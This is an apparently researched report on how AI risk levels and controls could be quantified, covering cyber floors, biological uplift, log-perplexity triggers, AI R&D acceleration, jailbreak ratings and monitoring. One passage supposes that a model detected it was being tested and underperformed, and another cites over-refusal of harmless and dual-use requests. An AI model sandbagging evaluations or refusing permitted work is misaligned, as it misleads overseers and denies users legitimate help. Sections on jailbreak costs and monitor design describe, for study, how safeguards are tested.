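Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber level, or floor, for all developers, but they don't derive it from the dollar figures. The lowest step of the floor uses TLO, a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 stages. A model reaches the floor if it completes the whole attack at least once with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in none of ten runs, GPT-5.5 in two and Mythos Preview in six. No model from before 2026 had completed it, and Anterola and colleagues argue that a change from never to sometimes is harder to dispute than a particular percentage. They say the floor would still apply if the harm estimates changed. Higher steps would cover models that find unknown flaws on their own or break into well-defended systems.

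This is a reasonable way to spot a new capability, and an outside tester could apply it, but it doesn't connect the capability to a tolerable amount of harm. The harm estimate gives a reason to care about the floor, but the floor would be the same whether the tolerance were $1 billion or $100 billion.

Anterola and colleagues also try to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This doesn't work with the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), because the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. It is about 0.25% for one success in ten runs. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of reaching the floor in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. They also want testers to fix the number of runs in advance, which helps. Requiring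 the lower end to be above a higher threshold, such as 5%, would deal with luck properly, but GPT-5.5's two successes in ten would then fall short, and someone would have to justify the 5%.

Two estimates of the same success rate also disagree. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack on a company's network, using figures from earlier work on ransomware. The simulation gives 60% for Mythos Preview. They use the 60% in their total and describe the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% instead would reduce the amount added by the two pathways that depend on this rate from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

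### Why there is no biological floor

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they decline to put numbers in it. In cybersecurity, an analyst can check attempts, success rates and losses against some kind of record. For sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a full attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but nobody could check them against past attacks.

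One paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Models already score near the maximum on tests of planning knowledge. On a test of practical virology, leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. There is little evidence for the later stages, which depend more on materials, equipment and hands-on skill. The paper found no test that covers all six stages, can still measure improvement in better models, and has been accepted outside a single company.

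Trials of whole attack plans come closest, but their results are ambiguous. A 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant difference between plans that people made with and without the language models of the time. In Anthropic trials that scored laboratory protocols, uplift rose from 1.82× with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97× with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the 2× threshold Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that the drop could be noise, or that the newer model detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

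They argue that help with planning matters little while the physical stages remain hard. But the chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling any of them doubles the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planning succeeds 50% of the time and everything after it 2% of the time, for an overall chance of 1%. Perfect planning would raise this to 2%, while raising the later stages to 20% instead would bring it to 10%. The hard stages matter more because they have more room to improve, but gains in planning still count until planning is nearly certain to succeed.

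An attacker who can choose among several ways of getting materials has a better chance than the estimate for any single route implies. The reassurance may also be temporary, because laboratory automation and specialised design tools could make the physical stages easier. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that this has begun.

They describe what a floor would look like but do not set one. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates many thousands of times to reflect their uncertainty. The floor would apply if the uplift at the 90th percentile exceeded a threshold such as 2× and came from the hard stages. The rule is cautious by design, because it applies once one simulated case in ten is above the threshold. A panel of very unsure experts could therefore trigger the controls when a more confident panel with the same central estimate would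 not.

Estimating the harm from a hypothetical amount of uplift is easier. Murray and colleagues describe work in which Righetti asks, for example, how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become if AI let an extra 10% of science undergraduates make a dangerous virus. Such an estimate could help a regulator decide how much uplift to tolerate, but a developer would still need to know whether its model provides that much.

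### Asking experts

Murray and colleagues fill such gaps by asking experts, as nuclear regulators do. They choose a test and rank its tasks by difficulty. Then they ask the experts what value each uncertain input would have if a given task were the hardest that a model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. A computer repeatedly draws random values from each expert's ranges and runs them through the risk model. This gives a range of possible harms for each test score, which is the connection missing from the invented example.

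Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, had ten inputs and five tasks, so each expert had to estimate up to 50 values, twice. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five different security specialists and asking it the same questions.

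The human experts agreed more on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Part of the difference may be that a probability can't exceed 1. They disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, so they were furthest apart on the models that matter most for a high level. They also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's might be expected to give a wide range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a value a third as large as the figure without AI, apparently without considering that figure.

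The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. A developer that used simulated experts because they were cheaper could end up with a much laxer level.

According to the estimates, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than for the world without AI, which lowered the average. Because the reductions come partly from these narrower ranges, they are weak evidence about how AI affects these hackers. Murray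 and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

They found no single input that mattered most across the scenarios. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack each drove the increase in some scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on one input wouldn't fix the estimate. They assumed that attackers have unrestricted access and didn't vary how the developer releases the model, which made the largest difference in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues.

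The method has some known gaps. The risk model doesn't account for the additional criminals who would presumably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed. It also probably underestimates harm where a few rare disasters cause most of the damage. The nine scenarios are only a sample of cybercrime, so someone has to estimate what share of it they represent before comparing their harm with a tolerance for all cybercrime.

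The tests also become too easy as models improve. One of the two tests in the 2025 study was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and the best model in the study solved 55% of them. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench as an indicator because scores had reached about 93%. Experts would have to repeat the exercise with a harder test to distinguish between newer models.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, counts the Murray method among the field's few foundational publications. Anterola and colleagues use the method's structure but not its expert panel or simulations, and they give their cyber figures as single values. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on biological and similar risks for the EU, and SaferAI, Murray's organisation, is in charge of the risk models.

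### Is this false precision?

A figure like $67.9 billion is mostly guesses multiplied together, though it looks like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no one can easily manipulate the total.

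Murray and colleagues reply that predictions made in words are worse than numerical ones. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is hard to prove wrong, but a developer that predicts a tenfold increase has to reconsider if the yearly figures don't change.

This works for a tenfold increase, but Anterola and colleagues estimate an increase of about 14%, on a total that researchers know only to within a factor of ten. A survey that used the same method every year might detect a 14% rise, but it would be hard to show how much of the rise was due to AI, let alone to one model. For biological weapons, the data to test a prediction would come from attacks that everyone hopes will never happen. So a numerical estimate is easier to refute in principle, but often only slightly easier in practice.

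The better argument is that a verbal level depends on the same guesses without stating them. Google DeepMind's cyber level refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anyone who decides that a model is below that level has taken a view on how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Two people can agree on the wording while one expects 10,000 attempts a year and the other expects 15,000. In the invented example, the success rate could rise by half under the first estimate but could not rise at all under the second. Writing the numbers down would at least show them what they disagree about.

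Publishing the inputs and ranges would keep most of that benefit without claiming to know the total to three digits. A developer could then act on conclusions that hold across the range. Anterola and colleagues try to do this. They are confident only that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, a conclusion that holds for every value in the range for the cost of cybercrime without AI.

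But that conclusion is robust mainly because $1 billion is small compared with the cost of cybercrime. If the tolerance were $50 billion, the low estimate of $13.6 billion would be acceptable and the central estimate of $67.9 billion would not. Nobody has yet chosen $1 billion or $50 billion as the amount of extra cybercrime that society should accept from an AI model. Until somebody chooses a tolerance, better estimates of harm won't be enough to set the level.

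## Can one general measure of capability serve as the trigger?

Setting a capability level for each danger requires a separate risk model, separate tests and a limit on acceptable risk, which nobody has chosen. A developer or regulator could avoid much of that work by choosing one measure of general capability and requiring controls when a model passes a set level on it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have done this with training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed doing it with log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI and Anthropic also have levels that depend on how fast AI is improving, regardless of which capabilities are improving.

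### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since used the same threshold in their laws on frontier models.

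GPT-4 was the best-known model when European legislators set their threshold, and outsiders estimated that its training used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The European threshold therefore covered the strongest models of 2023 and few others. The American threshold was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time, so it would first apply to the next generation.

Compute is simple to calculate, even before training starts. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained a model called MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days. Assuming each processor sustained $10^{15}$ operations a second, the total was about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is five times the European threshold and half the American one. An outsider who knows the size of a data centre can make a similar estimate.

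But the amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The developer Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it can match the text prediction of four leading open models with between 15 and 127 times less compute. At a factor of 15, a model that once took $10^{25}$ operations would take less than $7 \times 10^{23}$, far below both lines. These are the company's own figures, for one set of mathematics problems, and the reduction for general ability may be much smaller. Still, a threefold reduction would bring a model like GPT-4 under the European line. Regulators can lower the line, but it will then also cover weak models trained inefficiently.

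### Log-perplexity

A measure of what the training achieved would not have this problem. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and the result is a base model. For each position in a text, the base model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

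$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigned to the correct token at position $i$. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, $L$, is 1.15. Perplexity is $e^L$, or about 3.2 here, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

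On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexities for its base models since GPT-3.5, in the post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The test text is OpenAI's internal code. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. Soon afterwards Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base (apparently the same model as MAI-Base-2) scored 0.819 on the same text, in a statement reprinted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Suleyman called this roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

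The percentages below are $e^{-L}$, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
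| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | – |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Small differences per token add up over a long text. The gap between 0.91 and 0.76 is 0.15 per token, so over 100 tokens the newer model would typically give the real text a probability about three million times higher ($e^{15}$).

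Pachocki argues that the score will stay informative when other tests don't. Most modern benchmarks would have been pointless for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks of that earlier time. He also thinks models develop abilities that nobody has a test for yet. He therefore wants developers to agree not to pass a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor models better. PYMNTS, a business news site, noted that he set no value or date for the first limit.

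The score would also be available early enough to be useful. A developer can measure it during pretraining and stop the run if the score reaches the limit, whereas a trial like the one for Claude Opus 4 needs a finished model. Developers can often forecast the score by fitting a curve to results from smaller runs, as Magic did.

### Can developers compare their scores?

Comparing two developers' log-perplexities is of little use unless both use the same text and the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one developer's tokeniser cuts a file into 4,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 3,000, and both models give the whole file the same probability, with a total surprise (negative log probability) of 3,600. Log-perplexity is this total divided by the number of tokens, so it is 0.90 for the first model and 1.20 for the second, though they predict the file equally well.

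Bits per byte solves this, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Both models in the example get 0.43. Microsoft's model uses OpenAI's tokeniser, so its 0.819 needs no conversion, but Suleyman expects that other comparisons might need to be in bits per byte. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* already uses that unit to compare base models on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics.

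The choice of text is harder to settle. A developer that trains mostly on code will do well on OpenAI's code and perhaps badly on virology papers. OpenAI may also have trained on other parts of its own codebase, which would help its model predict the held-out part, so Microsoft's score could somewhat understate its model's capability. If every developer had the test text, some of it would probably end up in training data, and the scores would partly measure memorization. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's text "a special case". Pachocki acknowledges the problem and believes developers can find comparable measures if they are open with one another. A third party could hold a secret, varied set of texts and score every developer's base models on it, though developers would have to let that party run their unreleased models.

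### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

Comparable scores would still leave out everything developers do after pretraining. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are far more capable than their predecessors, but Pachocki concedes that this reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and about the same score for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. Tests of finished models give a very different picture of those years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four capability metrics that progress had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models.

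If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.85, GPT-5.2 would have been about as far from the limit as GPT-4 was. This is a serious failure for a safety trigger, because a company that accepts a limit on pretraining has a strong incentive to put more effort into the later stages.

Pachocki distinguishes between creating an AI's latent abilities in pretraining and bringing them out afterwards. GPT-4 could already reason step by step, which led OpenAI to train for it directly. Perhaps much of what GPT-5.2 can do was latent in GPT-4, and it was right to group the two models by their score. But in that case, the controls for GPT-5.2 would have been due in 2023, when nobody knew how to bring those abilities out. A developer can't easily base controls on everything people may one day get a model to do.

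The score may be a better guide to recent models, since Mowshowitz thinks pretraining has been improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge leap by GPT-6.2. But a trigger has to work whether or not gains come from pretraining, because nobody knows in advance where the next ones will come from.

### Is the chart right, and what does a score cause?

The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could be partly an artefact of the new tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it usually cuts text into fewer tokens, and each token is harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 would then be better than GPT-4. Publishing the scores in bits per byte would settle whether the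 tokeniser change accounts for some of the flat stretch.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the chart's shape comes from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it's possible, and says OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Scoring the same models on other texts would help, because an artefact of one codebase should disappear. It would also show whether newer models had improved mainly at code.

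The lowest possible score, or floor, is also uncertain. Some unknown share of any text is arbitrary, so no model can predict it perfectly. Lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the avoidable surprise if the floor is 0.30, but 44% if the floor is 0.60. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger leaps from one limit to the next.

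No one has shown that a particular score causes a particular ability, either. OpenAI's model began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, but many other things had improved by then, and Mowshowitz asks how much of the link reflects general improvement over time. Pachocki agrees that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. So the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a reason to expect surprises, but no one can use it to identify which abilities to guard against.

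Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a less accurate model can have lower perplexity, depending on how confident each model is. For example, suppose two models each predict 100 tokens. The first model ranks the correct token first 90 times, with a probability of 90%, but gives it a probability of 0.1% the other 10 times. Its log-perplexity is 0.79. The second model ranks the correct token first 80 times, with a probability of 70%, and gives it 20% the other 20 times. Its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.61, though it is wrong twice as often. Successive models from one developer will probably improve in both perplexity and accuracy, so this matters most when a regulator compares models from different developers.

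Microsoft's score offers a way to test whether perplexity tracks ability. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at its High level for cyberattacks, and MAI-2 Base predicts OpenAI's code about as well as Sol's base model does. If Microsoft's finished model is much weaker than Sol at cyberattacks, a limit based on perplexity alone would treat the two models as equally dangerous when they are not. If it is about as strong, that would be modest evidence for Pachocki's view, since models from two companies would have reached about the same ability at about the same score.

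### Composite indices

An index built from many tests avoids the problem with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because it measures finished models. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It gives each model a capability $C$ and each test a difficulty $D$, and finds the values that best fit all the published scores under the formula

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

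where $a$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Since most models have taken several tests of different difficulty, the index can put an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Anterola and colleagues point out that the index keeps working as long as some of its tests are still hard enough, and that Epoch can add new ones.

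The units depend on the formula, so ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points at the bottom. Scores also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use while answering and on the software around it. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different selection of tests, so its numbers aren't comparable with Epoch's. A developer that wanted to stay below a level could choose tests that its model does poorly on.

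A single index also hides the specific abilities that most capability levels describe. A model that improved greatly at virology but hardly at anything else would score barely higher on an index built mostly from mathematics and coding. No score on the index corresponds to the ability to help a novice make a weapon, so someone would have to link the two using expert estimates like those Murray and colleagues collected for cyberattacks.

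### Levels based on the speed of progress

An index is more useful for measuring how fast AI is improving, because it doesn't have to identify a particular danger. If AI speeds up AI research, every other risk arrives sooner and developers have less time to prepare controls. Anterola and colleagues propose a level that all three leading companies could accept. A model reaches this level if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They check this in three steps.

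1. Measure progress by a company's scores on the ECI.
2. Fit a trend, $r_0$, to a fixed period in the past, such as 2024. If the period kept moving, a steady acceleration would raise the trend as well, and the ratio might never reach five.
3. Compare the newest frontier model with one from the same company that is at least three months older. With scores $C$ and release dates $t$, the rate is

$$r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}}$$

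and the company has reached the level if $r/r_0 \ge 5$.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier, so the rate of increase was 43.6 points a year. This is 2.66 times the earlier rate of 16.4 points a year, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and well short of five times. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart. If each score were off by up to one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4, which is still below five.

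They chose five times for three months because it adds as much progress as Anthropic's doubling adds in a year. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, and three months at five times the speed produces fifteen months, so each adds twelve extra months. But the two rules can produce very different results. A company that kept up four times the normal speed for a year would gain three extra years of progress without ever reaching the five-times level. A level set at twelve extra months would cover both cases. On that measure, Mythos Preview had gained about seven months since Opus 4.5.

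Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their rule detects acceleration only after it has happened. By the time a model's score shows the acceleration, the model is already available to speed up research further. A company could also stay below the level by delaying a release, so the researchers would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company.

### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

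Anthropic's level requires that progress occur at double the rate without significant AI contributions, and that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean two successive ninefold gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain.

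The estimates rose during the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's September system card (the test report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5× or more. A system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put it at about 1.7×. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's report of 5 November, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that it didn't come from faster growth in training compute, so a compute threshold would have given little sign of the acceleration.

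METR could also include models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz says these raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×. Without them, he says, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. An outsider who used only public scores could have missed the acceleration.

Whether 1.9× amounts to a doubling depends partly on the uncertainty, since the interval includes 2, but even more on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with Anthropic's earlier rate, but Anthropic's wording refers to a rate without significant help from AI. If AI caused only slightly more than half of the acceleration, progress without it would have been about 1.45 times the earlier rate, and AI would have multiplied that by only about 1.3. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the multiple is 1.9. An older baseline would raise the multiple. Until version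 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic compared progress with 2018–2024, before reasoning models had their full effect. If progress in METR's baseline period was 1.5 times as fast as in those years (an invented figure), the total acceleration would be almost 2.9×.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the level. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy and accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check.

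Measures of what researchers produce are a poor substitute for the index. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while progress had only about doubled. Exaggeration may explain some of that gap. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. But some of the gap is probably real, since research also needs computing power, and a team that writes code faster may wait longer for its experiments.

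Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied more than a doubling of each researcher's effective output, if the code was as good as before and no wordier. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to reach Anthropic's level.

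### What a general measure could trigger

A general measure works best as a trigger for further testing. A developer could repeat all its tests for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's compute, log-perplexity or index score crossed a threshold, or when progress was a set number of months ahead of the earlier trend. Each measure has different blind spots, so using several would make a developer less likely to miss something.

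| Measure | When a developer can know it | How a dangerous model could stay below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient training |
| Log-perplexity | During pretraining | Gains after pretraining, or little training on text like the test set |
| Composite index | After testing a finished model | Great skill in one dangerous field and ordinary skill elsewhere |
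| Speed of progress | After months of faster progress | Late or secret releases, or a baseline that was already fast |

A reassuring general score shouldn't override a worrying result from a specific test, though. GPT-5.2's log-perplexity would not have justified giving it the same controls as GPT-4, and a model that helps novices make a virus needs safeguards even if it predicts OpenAI's code poorly. A general score also can't determine which safeguards to build. A log-perplexity of 0.69 might justify a pause in training, but a developer would still need separate tests to decide whether to filter questions about viruses, restrict hacking tools or limit what the model may do in the company's own research.

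## How can the strength of a control be put into numbers?

Once a model reaches a capability level, its developer has to decide whether the controls are strong enough. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For that requirement to be measurable, a control level must specify an indicator, a value and a description of the attacker. "Blocks 95% of harmful requests" leaves out the attacker, and the same safeguard might stop 95% of clumsy requests but 20% of an expert's.

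Few quantitative capability levels for controls exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum described controls for the most severe risks as nascent in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). In a report on thresholds from the same month, it said its members were still working on empirical ways to check that their controls work.

### Safeguards against misuse

The simplest indicator is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop. This share falls when people try to get past the safeguards. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, calls the drop the "Resilience Gap". It tested 39 models, and all scored lower under attack than in its ordinary safety test. The score under attack is therefore more useful for a control level.

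A control's strength also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan (2026) measures how AI systems respond to malicious instructions hidden in the content they process. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Argon's figure would mean about one success in 650 attacks. An attacker who tried 150 times would then have a 21% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the true figure could be higher. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

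A model that refuses everything stops every harmful request, so a developer also has to report how many harmless requests it refuses. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of about 1,000 harmful prompts with a similar harmless one. Each model gets a risk score for its answers to the harmful prompts and an "over-refusal" score for the harmless ones. But Scale AI ranks the models by risk score alone and puts the over-refusal score in parentheses, so a model could rank first by refusing almost everything.

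Developers can stop a larger share of attacks by blocking more ordinary work. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Anthropic doesn't consider the "low-risk dual use" group very worrying, but it blocks a large fraction of those requests anyway so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It set this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin stops more attacks without making the classifier any better at telling attacks from ordinary work. It can also hurt security, because some of the blocked users are trying to repair their own systems.

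A third indicator is the effort an attacker needs to find a weakness, which FAR.AI measures in dollars. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four models, using combinations of publicly documented techniques (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could say only that the cost was above $14,200.

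A dollar figure is easier to connect to a risk model than a refusal rate, because an analyst can compare it with what a criminal group could spend. But the cost of finding a jailbreak depends on who is searching. Random attacks made up two-thirds of the attempts on Grok but found only 63 of its 448 universal jailbreaks. The cost also applies only to the first person who finds a jailbreak, because everyone else can use it for free if that person publishes it.

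### Rating a single jailbreak

The cost of finding a jailbreak is also a poor measure of how much damage it could do. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft scale that takes both into account. It covers jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components.

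| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | About as much help as the model would give without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
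| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up the jailbreak's severity, while how easy it is to use and to find make up its likelihood. The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical. The capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Without the ceiling, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still score 9 out of 12 by being broad, easy to use and easy to find.

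Risk is usually calculated by multiplying likelihood by severity, but points can be added instead if each one stands for a constant multiple, such as ten times more. Adding the points then has the same effect as multiplying the quantities. Anthropic intended something like this for a similar draft scale it published in July 2026, in which each level is several times more serious than the one below. Such a scale cannot represent zero gain, so both scales need a special rule for it. Anthropic stops scoring if the gain is zero. It also lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it.

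Both scales measure the gain against what attackers can already get elsewhere, so the baseline changes over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

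A moving baseline keeps developers from wasting effort on jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new. But ratings from 2026 and 2028 are then not directly comparable, and a jailbreak's rating can fall because a competitor has released a capable model with poor safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that the choice of baseline for measuring risk was an open question.

The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Even the final version will rate jailbreaks rather than safeguards. A developer could turn these ratings into a control level by, for example, promising to fix every critical jailbreak within a day of learning about it, and then publishing how often it missed the deadline.

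### Monitoring

The basic measure of monitoring is the share of bad actions, by a model or its users, that it catches. That share means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are bad. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If the staff can check only 100 alarms a day, the company has to make the monitor less sensitive, and it may then catch only five or six of the ten. The figure to compare is therefore the share caught when the monitor raises no more false alarms than the staff can handle.

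*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines how OpenAI reviews model activity in several stages. First, classifiers that need little compute flag worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage to catch as much as possible. An AI reviewer then examines the flagged activity, and an investigating agent reconstructs anything that still looks suspicious. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the agent's transcript with network records before a person is alerted.

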